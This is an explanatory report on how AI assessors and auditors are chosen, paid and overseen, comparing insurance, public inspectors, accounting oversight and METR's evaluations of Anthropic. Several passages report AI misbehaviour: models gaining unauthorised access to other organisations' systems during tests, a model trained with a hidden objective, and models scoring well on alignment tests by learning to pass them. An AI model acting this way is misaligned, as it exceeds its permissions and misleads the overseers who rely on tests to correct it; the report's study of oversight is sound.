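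Cyber insurance is a recent comparison. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues studied American cyber policies in 2019 and found that some insurers had set prices by guessing or copying competitors, because they had so little data. In 2021 Jamie MacColl, Jason Nurse and James Sullivan of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think-tank, concluded that cyber insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped.

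Insurers became stricter only after ransomware attacks on many companies had led to large losses in 2020 and 2021 and given insurers data about the risk. They then raised prices, and many refused to cover companies that lacked basic protections such as a second step at login.

But when a loss was large and hit many companies at once, insurers looked for ways to stop covering it. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, and insurers refused to pay because they considered the attack an act of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck. From 2023, the Lloyd's insurance market required its members' cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks.

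#### Harms larger than any policy

An insurer ignores any harm above its policy limit. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion, and a safeguard costing $10 million a year would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 0.2% to 0.1%. The safeguard saves society $100 million a year on average, which is ten times its cost. It saves the insurer only $1 million a year, so the insurer has no financial reason to demand it.

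The American nuclear industry has a partial solution. Each reactor site must carry about $500 million of private cover, and if an accident costs more than that, all reactor operators contribute to a shared pool of more than $16 billion. This gives each operator a reason to worry about the others' safety. A pool for frontier developers would have far fewer members, and an accident that bankrupted one developer might frighten investors in the others just when those companies had to pay into the pool. Insurance could still cover the smaller, more common losses from frontier models.

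### Public inspectors

The government chooses public inspectors and pays them from taxes or mandatory fees, so they don't need to please the companies they inspect or sell them anything. This independence helps, but it doesn't guarantee effort, as New York City's weak checks on bias audits showed.

Government assessors can face political pressure in place of commercial pressure. American banks with state charters provide unusually good evidence, because federal and state supervisors take turns examining many of them on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared the two groups' ratings of the same banks and found that federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often. The difference seemed to come partly from state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and partly from their more limited resources.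 The researchers found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

A federal AI inspector might feel similar pressure from superiors. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" and promised that his administration would not hinder the industry's growth. By the end of the month he had signed the accord on outside auditors, which also calls for an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. An inspector whose superiors can change their views this quickly needs a fixed term and a budget they cannot easily cut.

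A public agency may also struggle to hire people who can find faults in the newest models, because frontier developers pay leading researchers far more than a civil servant earns. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the regulation AI needs to aircraft regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration lacked the staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A public inspector that has to borrow experts from the company it inspects may have a worse conflict of interest than a private assessor does.

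When a public inspector wrongly passes a system, the victims can sue the company but often cannot recover anything from the government, because American law protects many official decisions from lawsuits. The agency mainly faces bad publicity and angry legislators, which may make it too strict about visible risks and too relaxed about obscure ones.

### Which structure suits which system

The table compares the structures in the form their supporters propose.

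| Structure | Who chooses | Who pays | Who loses from a wrong pass | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client choice under a licence | The company, from a list | The company | Victims, the company and, if caught, the assessor | UL, whose approvals insurers required | Companies can still replace a strict assessor |
| Assignment from a common fund | A regulator | All covered companies, through a levy | Victims and the company, while the assessor risks future work | The Gujarat experiment | Needs repeat tests and enough capable firms |
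| Customers or investors | Those relying on the result | The same people | Customers, and investors up to their stake | Factory audits paid for by buyers | Free-riding |
| Insurers | The insurer | The company, through its premium | The insurer up to the policy limit, then the company and victims | Boiler and fire insurance | Exclusions, little data and capped losses |
| Public inspectors | The government | Taxpayers or companies | Victims and the company | Federal bank supervisors, who were stricter than state ones | Political pressure and scarce expertise |

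For a small deployer, the cost of an assessment matters most. A dental practice cannot pay $50,000 to have its appointment-booking chatbot assessed. But if the supplier sells the same chatbot to 5,000 practices, one assessment costs $10 per practice. The practices' insurers could choose the assessor and refuse cover for products that fail the assessment. Most failures in use would be small, and insurers would gradually learn from thousands of practices' claims which products cause trouble. They would still have to limit how much of their business depended on one model.

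Insurance works less well for mistakes that nobody claims for, such as wrong advice about a $50 fee. To catch these, a trade body or consumer group could test each chatbot with new questions every few months and publish the results. For the rest of the assessment, letting the client choose the assessor may be good enough if the customer sets the scope and anyone can repeat the tests. Employing national inspectors to check every booking chatbot would cost more than the harm it prevented.

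A frontier developer can easily afford an assessment, but its assessor has few other clients, and the worst accidents would cost more than any insurance policy would cover. These conditions favour having a regulator choose the assessor and pay it from a common fund, with public inspectors repeating some of the tests. A small team of inspectors could do this, because they would need to check only a sample of the work at a few companies. Insurers could add some pressure on developers to prevent ordinary losses.

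The laws and bills for frontier developers mostly let developers choose their own assessors instead, and this is the part of the market where losing a single client hurts an assessor most. Congress could change this without abandoning the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, the government would license IVOs and could order extra assessments. If the government also chose the IVO for regular assessments, and every very large developer paid into a fund to cover them, a developer could no longer dismiss an assessor for writing an unfavorable report.

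## Who checks the assessors

Even if a regulator chose the bank's assessor and paid it from a common fund, the regulator would still have to check whether the assessor had done the work. In Gujarat, researchers did this by sending technicians to repeat a fifth of the readings. Such checks can help no matter who pays the assessor, and accountancy has used some of them for more than 20 years.

### Six tools and what they change

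Each tool in the table changes at least one part of the honesty condition: the chance of exposure, the loss if exposed, or the client's leverage over the assessor.

| Tool | How it works | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | A higher body checks that the assessor is competent and impartial, and returns at intervals | Chance of exposure, and the loss if exposed |
| Inspection of files | Inspectors read the working papers from finished assessments | Chance of exposure |
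| Repeat testing | A second team repeats a random sample of the tests | Chance of exposure |
| Publication of scope and failures | Anyone can see what the assessor tested and who failed | Client's leverage and chance of exposure |
| Limits on changing sides | Staff must wait before joining a client or assessing a former employer | Client's leverage |
| Removal of a licence | An exposed assessor loses all its clients | Loss if exposed |

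In the earlier example, an honest bad report on the bank's chatbot cost the assessor $100,000 on average. A lenient report cost $60,000 on average, because it carried a 2% chance of losing $3 million. Suppose inspectors now read one file in 50 and recognise half of the lenient reports they see. The chance of exposure rises to about 3% and the average cost of leniency to about $90,000, which is still less than the cost of an honest report. If a second team instead repeats one assessment in ten and catches 60% of the lenient ones, the chance of exposure rises to about 8% and leniency costs about $240,000, more than an honest report.

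The other tools can have the same effect. If an exposed assessor also loses its licence and the total loss is $6 million, the inspectors' 3% is enough. Publishing failures may make inspectors unnecessary, because a bank gains less by dismissing an assessor if the bank's customers can already see that the chatbot failed. If publication cuts the added chance of losing the bank from 50 percentage points to 25, an honest bad report costs $50,000, which is less than leniency cost at the start.

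The tools also catch different faults. An inspector who reads a file can see that the assessor skipped half the questions, but may not notice that it marked the answers too generously, which a second team would notice. Neither would reveal that the scope was narrowed to please the bank, so someone has to publish the scope.

Limits on staff moving between assessment firms and their clients matter because the staff have interests of their own. A firm may have little to fear from losing a bank as a client, while the person leading the assessment hopes to work at that bank. Requiring a two-year wait before they can take a job there gives them less reason to be lenient.

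### The board that inspects American auditors

Until 2003, American accounting firms checked each other's audits of public companies. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review within weeks of Enron's collapse. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit whose members the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints. Public companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so an auditor can't switch to a more lenient inspector.

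The PCAOB inspects every year the audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients, and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose which audits to open, read the working papers and question the staff. The published report describes serious faults without naming the client. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay confidential if the firm fixes the problems within a year. The board can also fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies.

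In 2024 the inspectors found that auditors had signed an opinion without enough evidence in 39% of the audits inspected, down from 46% in 2023. For the Big Four's American firms, the share fell from 26% to 20%. These figures don't mean that the accounts were wrong, and they overstate how common the problem is because inspectors favour risky audits. The fall could reflect better audits or more lenient inspectors.

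Independent research suggests that inspections improve audits. Some governments, including China's, long refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, so in a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not. Those it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Countries that blocked the inspectors may have differed in other ways, but the two groups of auditors had not differed before inspections began, which makes this a fairly good comparison.

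Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that auditors issued more adverse opinions on clients' internal controls after inspectors criticised their tests of those controls as weak. The increase was specifically among clients whose accounts turned out to contain errors. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news after inspections started, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

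Inspection works best if the auditor can't predict which files the inspectors will open. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection, and staff revised some of the work before the inspectors saw it. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over this and cheating in training exams. An overseer therefore needs limits on its own staff moving to the firms it inspects, too. It also needs political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the plan.

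Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for the companies that build the most advanced AI. This non-profit body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. They also want philanthropists, investors, insurers and AI companies to fund public reviews of how good the auditors are. These reviews could start without a new law. But inspectors of AI audits would have much less to guide them than PCAOB inspectors, who can compare an audit file with standards that accountants have argued over for decades.

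### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

A bank that buys an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management can choose an accredited certification body. In Britain the accreditor is UKAS, which reviews the body's procedures and sends its own staff to watch some of the audits.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets out what certification bodies for AI management systems must demonstrate. Their auditors must understand AI and its risks, as well as how to audit a management system. They must also allow enough time for each audit, given the client's size and what it does with AI. The standard builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certification of management systems in general and forbids certification bodies from selling advice on the systems they certify. Someone who has advised a client must wait two years before auditing it.

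These rules address much of the self-review problem and should keep out firms that know nothing about AI. They also give a certification body an accreditation to lose. But the bank still chooses and pays the body, so the bank has as much leverage as before. Accreditation is also usually voluntary, and a firm without it can sell a certificate that looks much the same to a furniture chain.

Even an accredited body can do poor work. RINA was accredited when it certified the Karachi factory before the fatal fire. Because ISO/IEC 42006 concerns audits of management systems, it doesn't require anyone to test the chatbot.

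### What the UK decided to certify

In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT considered whether to certify the people who do AI assurance, the processes they use or the firms that employ them. It preferred to start with people. Certifying a process requires agreement on which processes work, and accrediting firms requires standards to assess them against, and both were largely missing. The department planned to bring together professional and standards bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of necessary skills, and later to build a certification scheme on these. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

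Certifying individual assessors is cheap and suits a market full of very small firms. An assessor who could lose certification would have more to lose personally from signing a misleading report. However, a certificate doesn't show whether its holder applied those skills to the bank's chatbot. A voluntary code is also weak unless someone investigates complaints and can expel members.

The government that wrote the roadmap left office in 2026, and its successor has marked the document as the previous administration's work. It is unclear how much of the plan will survive. The furniture chain still seems to have no official British register where it can look up the person who assessed the chatbot.

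The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, from September 2026, goes further and calls for one body to accredit and fund evaluators. This would combine accreditation with the common fund discussed earlier, so it would weaken the client's leverage and raise the chance of exposure.

### How much an audit can rule out

Two competent, honest audits can justify very different amounts of confidence if one auditor saw the developer's internal records and the other saw only public information. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible.

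| Level | What the auditor can say | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More about the company's risks as a whole, with more internal information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
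| AAL-3 | Conclusions that take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer keeps two versions of a model and gives the auditor the safer one. An AAL-1 auditor could describe that version accurately and never discover the other. An AAL-2 auditor who had interviewed staff and read training records might find it, but only an AAL-4 audit would rule out this deception.

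In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages as an ordinary customer would, failed. Four teams are too few to measure the effect of access, and they also differed in skill, but the result fits the idea behind the levels.

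The levels can mislead buyers. They describe how much an auditor was able to see, so a lenient auditor with excellent access could still put AAL-2 on a poor report. Brundage and colleagues address independence separately. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships, developers to offer all auditors standard terms so that developers can't shop for a favourable auditor, and staff who move between auditors and developers, in either direction, to observe cooling-off periods.

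### Independence without fees

Even a non-profit that charges nothing for its assessments, and so seems to avoid the client-pays problem, may depend on the developer for access, on the developer's employees for donations, and on the same small group of companies for its staff's next jobs.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that assess AI, has tried to set rules for this. Its standard AEF-1, from December 2025, includes a checklist for independent evaluations. The company being assessed must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest, and disclose conflicts such as shares in the company. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, adds that these evaluators should have no other significant business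 with the company and take no payment that depends on what they find. According to its *Governance*, Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum, so the evaluators are largely writing their own rules.

The computational social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the rules are far too weak. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traced how people and money move between the Forum's members, AI companies and a few charitable funders. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1, and *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined it for gaps.

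AEF-1's employment question covers only evaluation staff who work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month, or is negotiating to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about interests from the previous four years. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a METR assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed this itself, but a less careful evaluator could have left it out and still complied with AEF-1.

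Another gap is that AEF-1 lets an assessor evaluate a competitor of one of its shareholders, as long as it discloses the stake. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI research company, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025 and may still own those shares. A competitor's stake could make an assessor too harsh, which would mislead readers as badly as leniency would.

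Bak-Coleman also objects that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Some evaluators already disclose more than AEF-1 calls for. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. Transluce had taken no money from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations.

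Suppose an evaluator with a budget of $10 million gets the same 32% in donations from one developer's staff. If a harsh report on that developer raises the chance of losing those donations by five percentage points, it costs the evaluator $160,000 on average, more than it cost the bank's assessor in the earlier example. But the effect could easily be the opposite, because people who work at an AI company and give money to its critics may well want harsh reports, and may give more after one. Readers can't tell from the percentage alone which effect a harsh report would have, but they can ask.

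Evaluators' need for future access is the hardest problem to write a rule for. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who fears not being invited back after anything less than a glowing report. Nobody can detect this fear from a form, and disclosing it would change nothing. A developer could reduce it by committing to several years of access in advance, with no right to end the arrangement early.

Some of the other gaps would be easy to close by adding a few lines to the checklist that ask about the past four years and about job offers. An outright ban on recent employees would have a bigger downside, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. The Forum does not seem to have answered the second post, which appeared only on December 3.

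### METR's work on Anthropic

METR shows how an evaluator can be critical of AI companies while depending on them. Donations fund its work, and in 2025 it said that it had taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it had accepted free model access and computing credits.

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It calls Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would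 suppose.

The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its report, so they could test the report's reasoning but not its facts. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

By then the terms had improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access like an employee's and would publish its results. Boero's French trade-press report, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), explains that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted.

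In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

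In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. It also thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, and it published this finding even though it was awkward for the company.

The November team saw far more than the October reviewers but had to withhold the best material, while the reviewers could publish all of the little they saw. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, since rivals would read the report too. But the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, much as the furniture chain trusts the bank's assessor. A second evaluator with the same access could check that judgement, and the Forum's letter calls for companies to embed several and let them say publicly where they disagree.

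SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot act as a check on Anthropic at all, because it has too few staff, any authority it has lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and its people are too close to Anthropic's. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Financial auditors with such ties might have to withdraw.

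The record so far is better than this criticism suggests. Earlier in 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic still gave METR more access later, although the company was under unusual public pressure that year and might act differently in a quieter one.

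An outside check can also uncover problems before the assessor has read anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought its models might have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff collecting files for METR in August found records the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

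Anthropic's other evaluators include the consultancy Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. In December 2025, the two companies had announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Anthropic's models, which Accenture helps its clients adopt. On the day they announced the evaluation work, the Forum published its letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

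### What the White House accord requires

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. The company runs controls on its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that they work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

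The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "a start".

The accord does not define independence or set out who is qualified to be an auditor. Desai points out that two developers could therefore both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. He wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of the assessors' work. Schellman, the company Desai runs, would probably meet these requirements more easily than a new competitor, but they are still sensible.

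The board committee may be the most useful part of the accord. In American public companies, a committee of independent directors hires the financial auditor, so that the managers whose figures the auditor checks can't dismiss it. AI developers could give their committees the same power over safety auditors, which would reduce the managers' leverage. Mascellino describes the committee as receiving reports but doesn't mention any power to hire the auditor or duty to publish anything. The accord therefore creates work for assessors but leaves the chance of exposure, the loss if exposed and the client's leverage roughly unchanged.

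The European Union has at least begun work on defining the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop on the subject.

### What oversight costs

Oversight drives some assessors out of the market. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small American audit firms stopped auditing public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. On average, the firms that left had done worse work than those that stayed, and their former clients' new auditors were more likely to warn that the company might fail. Investors probably gained from this. But there are far fewer AI assessors to lose, particularly for the most advanced models.

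Accreditation raises prices, especially at small firms. If it costs $60,000 a year in fees and staff time, an assessor with six clients has to add $10,000 to each bill, while one with 200 clients adds $300. The large accountancy firms could easily absorb the cost, but many specialists could not. An overseer could charge fees in proportion to revenue, and inspect a company that tests booking chatbots less often than one that assesses frontier models.

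The most serious drawback of written standards may be that they fix today's methods in place. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" suggests the science is more advanced than it is. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and a model may score well on an alignment test because it learned in training to pass such tests. Governments' AI institutes are at an early stage too. Their international network completed its first guidance on good practice only in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). An inspector who marked assessors down for departing from a standard written now could punish those with better ideas.

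An overseer can avoid some of this by checking what assessors find instead of how they look for it. Outside bodies already check blood-testing laboratories this way, by sending them samples whose contents the bodies know. An AI overseer could plant ten faults in a copy of a chatbot, including a wrong answer about late fees, and send it to every firm that wants a licence. A firm that found nine could use whatever methods it liked, but a client such as a furniture chain would have little reason to trust certificates from a firm that found two.
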